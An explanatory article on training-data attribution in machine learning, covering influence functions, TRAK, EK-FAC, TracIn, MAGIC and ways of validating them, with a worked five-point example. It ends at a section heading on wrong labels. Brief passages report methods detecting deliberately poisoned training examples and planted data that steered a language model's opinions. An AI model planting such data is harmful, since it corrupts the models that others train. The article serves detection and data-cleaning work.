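# Global and local training-data explanations: finding outliers, curating data, editing models and judging trustworthiness

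## How training examples explain a whole model or a single prediction

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behavior back to its training data. They typically give each training example (an input with its label or target text) a score for its effect on the model or on one of its outputs. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) also describes methods that score whole datasets or single tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but most of the work it reviews scores individual examples.

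The scores support both local and global explanations. A local explanation ranks training examples by their effect on one prediction or one defined behaviour. For example, a radiologist might want to know which old scans contributed most to a classifier flagging a new one. A global explanation ranks examples by their effect on the whole model, which makes it a more natural starting point for someone cleaning a dataset before retraining, with no particular prediction in mind.

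### Loss, gradient and decision boundary

The loss measures how wrong a model is on one example. Training adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, to minimize the average loss over the training set.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. A positive entry means a small increase in that parameter would raise the loss. Examples the model fits well have gradients near zero, and examples it fits badly usually have large ones. When training has reached the lowest average loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, since otherwise some small step would lower it further.

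A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. If each input has only two measurements, one can draw the boundary as a line on paper. Changing the model's parameters shifts the line, and the inputs it passes over change class.

An outlier is an example that differs markedly from the rest of the data. It may carry a wrong label or a measurement error, or it may be correct but rare, like the 5 kg newborn in the textbook chapter *Influential Instances*. Whether an outlier matters to the model depends on its label as well as its distance from the other data.

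### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

The simplest way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. For a single test case, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines it as the test loss after removal minus the test loss before, so a helpful example has a positive effect.

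*Influential Instances* measures how each of 222 penguins affects a classifier that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. This requires retraining the model 222 times, leaving out one bird each time. Removing the most influential bird changed the predicted probability of "female" by an average of 1.2 percentage points across the dataset. The same retrained models can also explain a single prediction. Birds with deep bills had the most influence overall, but the prediction for penguin number 8 was most influenced by birds with both deep bills and a high body mass. With 1,000 training examples and a model that takes a day to train, the same method would take almost three years.

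The influence function estimates the effect without any retraining. It starts from a gentler intervention than removal. Give example i a little extra weight ε in the training objective and work out how the best parameters shift:

1. At the old optimum the average loss has zero slope. The extra weight adds a slope of ε times g_i, where g_i is the gradient of example i's own loss.
2. The parameters have to move until the slope is zero again. The distance depends on how sharply the loss curves, which the Hessian H records: the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The shift per unit of extra weight is −H⁻¹g_i.
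3. Multiplying that shift by g_test, the gradient of the loss on the test case, turns a change in parameters into a change in test loss.

Flipping the sign, so that a positive score means a helpful example, gives the formula

**I(test, i) = g_test · H⁻¹ · g_i**

Influence is positive when giving example i more weight lowers the loss on the test case, and negative when it raises that loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) uses this convention, but *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the opposite one, which often causes confusion when comparing papers. Each of the n training examples starts with weight 1/n in the average, so removing one changes its weight by −1/n. The formula therefore predicts that removing example i shifts the parameters by H⁻¹g_i/n and raises the test loss by I(test, i)/n.

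An example's influence depends on both g_i and H⁻¹. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, g_i is scaled by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, so an example that the model confidently gets right has almost no influence, while a badly fitted one has a lot. H⁻¹ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move further in directions where those points hardly curve the loss, because moving that way raises the loss only slightly.

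One example is a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Without H⁻¹, every training seven appeared helpful for a test image of a seven, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some degree. With H⁻¹, many of the sevens turned out to be harmful.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks generally meet neither condition, which is one reason other estimators exist, including methods that follow the model through training or retrain it on random subsets of the data.

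### One table of scores, read by column or by row

The influence scores form a table with one row per training example and one column per test case. A local explanation uses a single column. The largest positive entries correspond to the training examples that lowered the loss on that test case the most, and the most negative entries correspond to those that raised it the most.

A global explanation needs one number for each training example. One candidate is ‖H⁻¹g_i‖, the size of the parameter change that extra weight on the example would cause. This number doesn't require a test case, but it depends on the units of the parameters, and a large parameter change may not alter many predictions.

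Self-influence, g_i · H⁻¹ · g_i, is the influence of a training example on its own loss. Under the assumptions above, it is never negative. A high value means that the model's loss on the example would rise steeply if the example were removed from the training set, so Hammoudeh and Lowd treat self-influence as a measure of memorisation. The model fits a memorised example because it was in the training set, with little contribution from the other examples.

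The last candidate is an example's average influence over a validation set, a collection of cases held back from training. Of the three, it is closest to what a developer usually cares about, because it estimates whether giving the example more weight in training would lower the loss on new data. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sum over the validation set, which ranks the examples in the same order.

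An average can hide large effects on individual cases, though. An example with an influence of +60 on one validation case and −60 on another averages zero, the same as an example with no effect on either. If the training set itself is used for validation, every example's average is zero, because the training gradients add up to zero at the optimum.

Nahin and colleagues partly address the problem by keeping a separate total for each class. This lets them distinguish examples that help every class, examples that harm every class, and examples that help one class but harm another. Two examples with opposite trade-offs can together help both classes, so they adjust the weights of many examples jointly instead of judging each example individually.

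*Towards Dys-XAI* (2026), on software that grades the severity of the speech disorder dysarthria, also takes a middle course, averaging each training recording's influence over the test recordings at one severity level. Another remedy is to drop the signs of the influences before adding them up. The overall penguin score did this, as did *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) when ranking training images to find wrong labels. The total then no longer distinguishes helpful influence from harmful influence.

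### Five points and one slope

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate how much a single outlier can affect a fitted model with a point at x = 5, y = 1.2 among data from the line y = 2x. A smaller version that is easy to work by hand has the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), plus the outlier (5, 1.2). The model is y = wx, a line through the origin whose only parameter is the slope w, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − wx)².

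Least squares gives a slope of w = Σxy / Σx² = 66/55 = 1.2. Without the outlier, the slope is 60/30 = 2, and the line passes through all four remaining points. Removing the outlier raises the slope by 0.8, which is the outlier's leave-one-out effect.

The influence function uses the gradient of each example's loss, which is −x(y − wx). At w = 1.2 the line predicts 6 for the outlier, so the error is 1.2 − 6 = −4.8 and the gradient is 24. The second derivative of each loss is x², so their average, H, is 55/5 = 11. The predicted change in w from removing the outlier is 24/11 divided by the number of examples, 5, which gives 0.44. This estimate has the right sign but is only a little more than half the true change.

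The table below gives the same quantities for all five points, and their influence on two invented test cases, (6, 12) and (6, 2.4).

| Training example | Gradient g_i | Predicted change in w on removal | True change in w | Self-influence | Influence on (6, 12) | Influence on (6, 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.8 | −0.015 | −0.015 | 0.06 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| (2, 4) | −3.2 | −0.058 | −0.063 | 0.9 | 8.4 | −8.4 |
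| (3, 6) | −7.2 | −0.131 | −0.157 | 4.7 | 18.9 | −18.9 |
| (4, 8) | −12.8 | −0.233 | −0.328 | 14.9 | 33.5 | −33.5 |
| (5, 1.2) | 24 | 0.436 | 0.800 | 52.4 | −62.8 | 62.8 |

The influence function's prediction for the outlier is far off because it extends the initial rate of change in a straight line, while the actual effect accelerates as the outlier loses weight. Suppose the outlier's weight, a, falls gradually from 1 to 0 while the other four examples keep theirs. The best slope is then w = (60 + 6a)/(30 + 25a). Halving the weight raises w from 1.2 to about 1.48, and removing the other half raises it to 2.

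The acceleration comes from the outlier's leverage, which is the share of the total curvature that the point itself supplies. The outlier has the largest x and therefore the highest leverage, 25/55 or about 0.45. The influence function divides the gradient of 24 by the full curvature of 55, but removing the outlier leaves a curvature of only 30, which gives 24/30, or 0.8. Dividing the original estimate by 1 minus the leverage gives the same answer. For the point (1, 2), whose leverage is 1/55, this correction hardly matters.

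Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose this correction for a broad class of models. In logistic regressions on image, text and audio data they found that the ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removing examples, and that the corrected version came much closer. (They sum the Hessian over the examples instead of averaging it, so their H for the five points would be 55 and their formula has no division by n.)

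Not all of the gap is error, because the influence function gives exactly the right answer here for a very small change in weight. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate approximation errors from differences in the question being asked. They used a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could compute the effects accurately, and found that removing examples produced a different ranking from giving them extra weight. Replacing the test loss with the classifier's raw score also changed the order, even with everything else held the same. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed in training and which output the researchers measured. In the five-point fit, however, the order stays the same.

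High self-influence doesn't always indicate bad data. In the self-influence column, the outlier ranks first by a wide margin, but (4, 8), a valid point, comes second. That point's score is high because it lies far out and because the outlier has pulled the fitted line away from it. If we delete the outlier and refit the line, the self-influence of (4, 8) drops from 14.9 to zero. An example's global score depends on the other training examples, so it can change when they do.

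The model's errors on the two test cases are equal and opposite, so the outlier's influences on them cancel and average to zero, even though the outlier moves the model more than any other point. Removing the outlier completely would reduce the loss on (6, 12) from 11.5 to 0 but raise the loss on (6, 2.4) from 11.5 to 46.1. The straight-line estimate does not capture this net increase in loss.

By absolute value, both test columns rank the five training examples in the same order as self-influence does. Any test case with a non-zero gradient would give this order, because with one parameter every entry in a column is g_i multiplied by the same constant. A local explanation can therefore add only signs to the ranking.

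Local explanations are more useful in models with several parameters, where training examples can push in different directions. Suppose a model has two parameters and, for simplicity, H is the identity matrix, so H⁻¹ changes nothing. Example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has the gradient (0, 1). A ranks first on both parameter change and self-influence. But for a test case with the gradient (0, 2), A's influence is 0 and B's is 2, so the local ranking puts B first.

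In practice, the global and local rankings can overlap. Barshan and colleagues note that an example that shifts the model's parameters by a very large amount tends to have a large influence on many test cases, and they found the same few outliers near the top of the list for quite different inputs. To address this, they proposed relative influence, a score that discounts an example's effect on the model as a whole.

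### Where the methods and the words come from

Statisticians developed these tools for small regressions. Barshan and colleagues credit the influence function to Jaeckel (1972) and Hampel (1974), who worked in robust statistics. This field studies estimates that a few bad data points cannot change much. Ordinary least squares is not robust, because a single extreme enough point can move the fitted line arbitrarily far.

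In 1977 R. Dennis Cook introduced Cook's distance, a global score that adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when one point is removed from the data, then rescales the total. Computing it doesn't require refitting the model. Covert and Lee's university lecture *Instance explanations* (2022) gives the closed form D = (e²/ds²) · h/(1 − h)², where e is the point's error, h its leverage, d the number of parameters and s² the mean squared error, adjusted for the number of parameters. Among the five points, the outlier has a distance of 3.3 and (4, 8) has a distance of 0.56. *Influence Sketching* (2016) summarizes the formula as discrepancy times leverage, both of which are high for the outlier.

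Koh and Liang brought the influence function to modern machine learning in 2017. The main obstacle was H, which has a row and a column for every parameter and is far too big to compute for a large network. They showed how to compute the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without constructing H, and most later work on attribution builds on or disputes their method.

The statistical literature uses "global" and "local" to describe the size of an intervention rather than the number of predictions being explained. Global influence often means the effect of deleting a case, as it does in *Incorporation of frailties into a non-proportional hazard regression model and its diagnostics* (2020). Local influence means the effect of minor perturbations to a model, an approach that Cook set out in 1986 and that *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (2008) develops further.

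Machine-learning authors sometimes call whole methods "global" or "local". The thesis *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), for example, classifies influential examples as global explanations. Yolcu and colleagues more finely describe methods that retrain on many subsets of the data to explain one test prediction as local in the input but global in the model, because the result describes the learning procedure rather than one trained network. Data valuation, which scores examples by their effect on overall performance, is global in both respects. Covert and Lee say more simply that the same scores can explain either a single prediction or a whole model, and the table of influences supports this.

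### The uses claimed for each kind

In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey methods that explain models by showing real data. They write that global explanations identify outliers and the training examples that most shape the decision boundary, which helps people curate data by deciding which examples to remove, correct, keep or weight more heavily, and that local explanations show how to alter the model in a desired way. But the survey describes influential examples as harder to interpret than examples that merely resemble the input, calls their effectiveness for trustworthiness "unclear", and recommends user studies.

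These claims can be tested. If the first is right, people who check a dataset in order of a global score should find wrong labels sooner than people who check it at random or in order of loss alone, and removing high-scoring examples should move the boundary more than removing others. If local explanations can guide changes to a model, editing the examples at the top of a column and retraining should change the targeted behaviour and little else. Testing the claim about trust requires experiments in which people see training examples and then decide whether the model is right.

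The five-point fit gives some reason to doubt such a clean division of labour. The column for a single test case revealed the outlier just as well as self-influence did. Deleting the outlier, the obvious way to repair that one prediction, also changed the slope for every input.

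## Computing the scores and checking that they hold up

Retraining a neural network without each example in turn usually takes too much compute, and the Hessian is too large to store, so people estimate the scores. Estimation methods differ greatly in how much compute they need and often rank examples differently, so anyone who plans to use a score to delete data or explain a decision needs a way to test it.

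### Retraining on subsets: datamodels and TRAK

Leave-one-out retraining needs the data, the training code and n + 1 training runs for n examples, and it yields both local and global scores. Besides the computation required, its main drawback is noise, because removing one example from a large dataset often changes a network less than retraining with a different random seed (the number that sets the initial parameters and data order).

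Datamodels work with larger removals. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on a test case, and fits a linear regression to the results:

**predicted output = b + θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ**

Here wᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient θᵢ is the example's score, which is roughly the average change in the output from including it. Each test case needs its own regression but can reuse the same trained models, so datamodels can also fill the whole table of scores. Because the regression has one coefficient per training example, it needs a very large number of trained models, which restricts the method to networks that train quickly.

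TRAK approximates a datamodel using only a few trained models. It treats the network as a linear model whose input features are the network's own gradients, because linear models have a closed formula for the effect of each example. TRAK computes the gradient of the model's output for every training example and test case, and shrinks each gradient to a manageable length by multiplying it by a random matrix. If φ is a shrunken gradient and Φ the table of all the training ones, the score is

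**TRAK(test, i) = φ_test · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ_i · (1 − p_i)**

averaged over the trained models, where p_i is the probability that the model gives to example i's own label. The formula closely resembles the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. With k models, N training examples and n test cases, TRAK needs k(N + n) gradients, according to Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. Adding test cases is therefore cheap, and the same gradients yield local and global scores.

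### Approximating the curvature: EK-FAC

The influence function needs only one trained model, plus some way of handling the Hessian. For large language models a common choice is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature:

1. Ignore the curvature between different layers, so that each layer has a separate block of the matrix.
2. Approximate each block by combining two small matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. This works because a layer's gradient is itself built from products of inputs and output gradients.
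3. Find the main directions of the two small matrices and re-estimate the curvature along each combined direction from the data.
4. Add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature, so that no direction is completely flat and the inverse exists.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total. After this one-off calculation, EK-FAC requires one gradient for each training example and each test case. Because applying the inverse now takes little compute, EK-FAC can produce self-influence as well as local scores.

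In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four GPUs to run EK-FAC on language models with up to 110 billion parameters. In these runs they tested speed and memory on 512 training sequences. They measured the accuracy of the scores only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Using only the last layer: representer points

A cheaper option looks at a network's last layer alone. If training included weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the last layer has reached its optimum, the model's raw score for a class is exactly a sum over the training examples. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give each example's term as

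**R(test, i) = α_i · (f_i · f_test), with α_i = −(1/2λn) · ∂L_i/∂Φ_i**

In this formula, f is the output of the last hidden layer, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and ∂L_i/∂Φ_i is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the model's raw score for it. An example contributes a lot if the model fits it badly and represents it much like the test case. The size of α_i doesn't depend on the test case, so it can serve as a global score.

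The calculation needs one pass of each example through the network, usually after refitting the last layer. It leaves out each training example's effect on the earlier layers. It also explains the class score instead of the loss, so when the model misclassifies a test case, a training example that supports the predicted class gets a positive score even though it increases the loss.

### Adding up the training steps: TracIn

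Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes one example or a small batch and moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of its loss. The learning rate η scales each step. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed crediting each training example with the fall in test loss at the steps that used it. In this ideal form, with one example per step, the credits add up to exactly the total fall in test loss over training.

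The five-point fit shows how TracIn differs from leave-one-out. Suppose the slope starts at 0 and takes one step per point, in order, with a learning rate of 0.01. The loss on the test case (6, 12) falls from 72 to 42.1. The four valid points lower it by 1.4, 5.5, 11.2 and 15.9, and the outlier raises it by 4.1. But if the outlier comes first, its step lowers the test loss by 4.3, because the outlier also fits better with a slope above 0. The influence function, which uses only the finished model, gave the outlier the largest harmful score. TracIn divides the change in test loss over one training run among the examples, so an example's share can depend on when it was used.

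Measuring the test loss at every step would mean knowing the test case before training starts. The practical version approximates each fall by a product of gradients and evaluates it only at saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers routinely keep:

**TracIn(test, i) = Σ_k η_k · (g_test at checkpoint k) · (g_i at checkpoint k)**

TracIn requires one gradient per example per checkpoint and no Hessian. The formula also gives self-influence scores, so TracIn supplies both kinds of ranking. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that the gradient approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were the most informative, because gradients late in training are small.

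### Differentiating through the whole run: MAGIC

TracIn does not account for later training steps, which may undo or amplify an earlier change. Ilyas and Engstrom account for these effects exactly. They treat the final test loss as a function of the weight given to each training example and differentiate it through every training update. The algorithm starts from the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backward through the saved training states, adding up each example's contribution. The predicted change in test loss from removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

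The linear datamodeling score tests the predictions by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining on the rest each time, and computing the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual test losses. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photos, MAGIC scored 0.96 when 1% of the data was removed, while the better of EK-FAC and TRAK scored about 0.25. On a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing.

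Part of that gap comes from the choice of test. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the random seed fixed, so the retrained models differed only in their data. TRAK is designed to predict the average over many seeds, so effects specific to the fixed seed count as errors in its predictions. Still, someone investigating an existing model usually wants to know about that model rather than the average over seeds.

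MAGIC requires training to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the data weights have orderly effects, so some standard training recipes need adjusting first. It also needs three to five times as much compute for each test case as training the model does. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of test cases, while theirs hardly grows.

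*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed per prediction. One backward pass, which the paper calls a replay, can handle any weighted combination of test losses as easily as a single loss. A global score based on average validation loss therefore needs only one replay, the same as one local explanation.

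When many predictions each need a local explanation, the SPELL method uses a limited number of combinations and reconstructs each prediction's scores from the results. With 100 replays for 500 CIFAR-10 test images, it reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 replays. On a small language model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.995. A fifth of the replays therefore gave about half the score, and each replay also needed an extra forward calculation through the training run.

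A second method, MAGE, recovered the table of scores with much lower squared error but reached only 0.34 on CIFAR-10. Squared error depends mostly on the few predictions with very large scores, so a method can reproduce most of the table's total and still rank the examples poorly for a typical prediction.

### Why influence functions disagree with retraining

The most direct way to check a score is to retrain the model and compare the actual effect with the estimate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) did this for influence functions on a range of networks. The first networks tested were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly and were trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered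 the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

Using an approximate Hessian instead of the exact one made only a marginal difference on Iris, so a more exact calculation would not have helped much. Basu and colleagues attribute the errors to the straight-line extrapolation, which becomes less accurate as the loss curves more sharply in deeper networks. Accuracy also varied with the test case. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset of images, even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy results.

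Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from retraining that starts at the existing parameters. The influence function describes only the neighbourhood of the existing ones.
- **Damping.** The constant λ acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
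- **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training without an example then changes the model partly because it is further training.
- **Extrapolation.** This is the straight-line error already seen in the five-point fit.
- **Solving.** The product with the inverse Hessian is itself approximate.

Across their tasks the first three parts caused most of the mismatch. For most networks, the extrapolation and solving errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of something other than the leave-one-out effect. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out the objective, which for removing one example i amounts to minimising

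**(average change in the model's outputs) − (1/n) · (loss on example i) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²**

where θ₀ stands for the current parameters and θ for the new ones. The result is a model that has become worse on example i while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. The "change in outputs" is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss. For squared error it is half the squared difference.

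In the five-point fit without damping, minimising this objective for the outlier gives a slope of exactly 2, the same as leave-one-out. With λ = 6, it gives 1.6. The two quantities can therefore match in a simple model that has finished training, but damping, unfinished training and multiple solutions make them differ.

This answers only some of the criticism. Basu and colleagues' Iris experiments already restarted from the trained parameters, so different starting points can't explain the drop to 0.51. The PBRF is also useful only if it measures what the user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it can be used to find influential or mislabelled examples, but a developer who intends to delete data and retrain from scratch needs to know how that would change the model.

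Later work has largely adopted the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) states its aim in terms of the PBRF, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor practical results. *Groups Don't Move as One* checks its estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining. A match with the PBRF confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that deleting the examples would change a newly trained model.

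MAGIC's results support the view that extrapolation is not the main problem, at least for small removals. MAGIC also extrapolates linearly, but from an exact derivative of the actual training run. Its predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is removed and get worse when 20% is removed.

### Errors along the training path

Methods that follow the training run also have errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest to a mismatch in the optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into steps. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. The paper derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions with retraining that skips an example at a single step and keeps everything else about the run the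 same.

| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (MNIST digits) | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network (MNIST digits) | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 language model | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

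The figures are Spearman correlations with the retraining result. Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much. In the first row, the correlation improved sixfold, but the scores were still almost useless. Each step adds a small extrapolation error proportional to its length, and the errors accumulate until the end of training, so scores are most reliable for examples the model saw late and with short steps. Deng and colleagues also give a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors. Its ranking correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true one.

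The AdamW formula can match MAGIC for a short run. In Liu and colleagues' test on GPT-2, which used 512 training sequences and the same narrow form of retraining, the formula scored 0.845 against MAGIC's 0.833 and took less time.

### When the random seed changes the scores

Retraining is a sound reference only if repeating it produces the same result. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained a small network on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then repeated the training with different initial parameters or a different data order. They correlated the scores from each pair of runs.

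| Method | Different initial parameters | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Influence functions, exact Hessian | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Leave-one-out effects from one run had almost no relation to those from the next. The task may exaggerate this instability. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, and removing one zero out of 500 hardly affects any prediction, so the differences between runs could be mostly noise. TracIn and representer points were fairly consistent in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results, although they describe all the methods as unstable.

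However, consistent scores can still be wrong. The most consistent methods, including representer points, did worst at finding deliberately poisoned training examples. Averaging scores over several training runs improved every method on at least one of the two datasets, and TracIn with averaged scores performed best.

Averaging over training runs can still hide an important difference. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten. The averages are equal, but a developer who will train once should remove the first, and one who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

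Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a statistical test. An example is influential if an observer could easily tell the spread of results from many training runs with it from the spread of results from many runs without it. They prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this comparison approaches a comparison between two bell curves. Influence can then be expressed as a single number, the distance μ between the curves, with a sign for the direction.

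The algorithm estimates μ within one training run by comparing the gradients of random batches that include the example with those of batches that exclude it. Because the gradient samples come from successive steps of that run, they capture the variation between batches more directly than the variation between initial parameters. On a digit classifier, the algorithm's selections were much more consistent across shuffles of the data than those of influence functions, TracIn or TRAK. On Llama-3.1-8B, it identified planted examples that steered the model's opinions.

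The right way to handle randomness depends on the purpose. Fixing the seed, as MAGIC does, makes sense for explaining a decision by a deployed model. For cleaning data, an average or a test across runs is more relevant, because the next model will have a new seed.

### Planting the answer in the data

A third kind of check avoids retraining by constructing data for which the right answer is known in advance. Yu, Wang and colleagues released the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026). They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same made-up word. Only the documents stating a fact can have taught it to the model, so a good method should rank them first. The benchmark scores each method by recall. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share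 of them that appear among the N highest-scoring documents.

When a single document stated each fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents worded like the test question but about something else. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's also declined. On a harder task with invented sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, did well throughout, partly because the documents contained distinctive names.

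Some loss under repetition is to be expected. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them changes the model little, so even perfect leave-one-out scores would be small for all 50. Pruthi and colleagues raised this objection to leave-one-out in 2020, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrated it with pairs of neighbouring data points that determine a decision boundary only together.

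But Yu and colleagues show that much of the failure arises because a document's score averages over all its tokens, and only a few of them carry the fact. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. Once the model has learned the fact, p is close to 1, and the tokens it learned the fact from contribute almost nothing to the score. A confidently classified example has almost no influence in logistic regression for the same reason.

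Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In a test with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, the recall of a plain product of gradients rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with token selection alone, to 0.35 with log-odds alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across the benchmark, six methods gained an average of 35 to 72 percentage points.

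They also tested the change on a separate benchmark of real facts, by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Switching to log-odds increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Token selection made little further difference. Retraining gives better evidence than recall alone because it shows that the model depended on the documents the method found.

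### Whether the methods agree with each other

Two methods that both measure the effect of training examples well should rank those examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families according to what they compare: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

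Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing gives 50%. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently scored above 75%. Across families, only the pairing of word overlap with embeddings passed 65%. These patterns changed little from one base model to another.

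Even within the gradient family, scores with and without the Hessian had almost no correlation over the full ranking, though each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each test case. That weight can be negative, so reversed rankings also count as predictable, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

A developer who wants to use a low-compute method to shortlist documents for a compute-intensive one should therefore choose both from the same family. "The most influential training examples" for a language model's answer can also be largely different documents depending on the software used. Developers can't tell from agreement between methods which family is right, so the retraining checks are still necessary.

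### Matching the method to the task

| Task | Method | Kind of score | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a few predictions of one existing model | MAGIC | Local | 3–5 training runs per prediction; needs smooth training |
| Explain many predictions of a large model | EK-FAC, with log-odds gradients | Both | One curvature estimate, then one gradient per example |
| Rank a whole dataset by self-influence | TracIn or EK-FAC | Global | Saved checkpoints for TracIn; damping for EK-FAC |
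| Rank a dataset by its effect on average validation loss | One MAGIC replay | Global | 3–5 training runs in total |
| Score data from a short fine-tuning run | AdamW formula | Both | Full training record; low learning rate |
| Predict how newly trained models will behave on average | Datamodels; TRAK as a cheaper substitute | Both | Very many models, or a few with lower accuracy |
| Get a quick first look at related examples | Representer points | Both | Ignores all layers but the last |
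| Find documents that state a given fact | Keyword search, then EK-FAC | Local | Search alone doesn't show that the model used them |
| Confirm a shortlist before acting on it | Remove the whole group and retrain with several seeds | Both | One training run per group and seed |

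## Finding outliers and wrong labels

The most direct use of a global explanation is to search a dataset for mistakes. Nobody can check a million examples by hand, so the aim is to put the likely errors at the front of the queue. The usual procedure relies on self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss:

1. Train a model on the data as it stands, errors included.
2. Compute the self-influence of every training example.
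3. Sort the examples from highest to lowest.
4. Have a person inspect them from the top until the time or money runs out.
5. Correct the wrong labels.
6. Retrain the model on the corrected data.

Anyone who wants a second round should compute the scores again, because they depend on the rest of the data.

### Why a wrong label scores high

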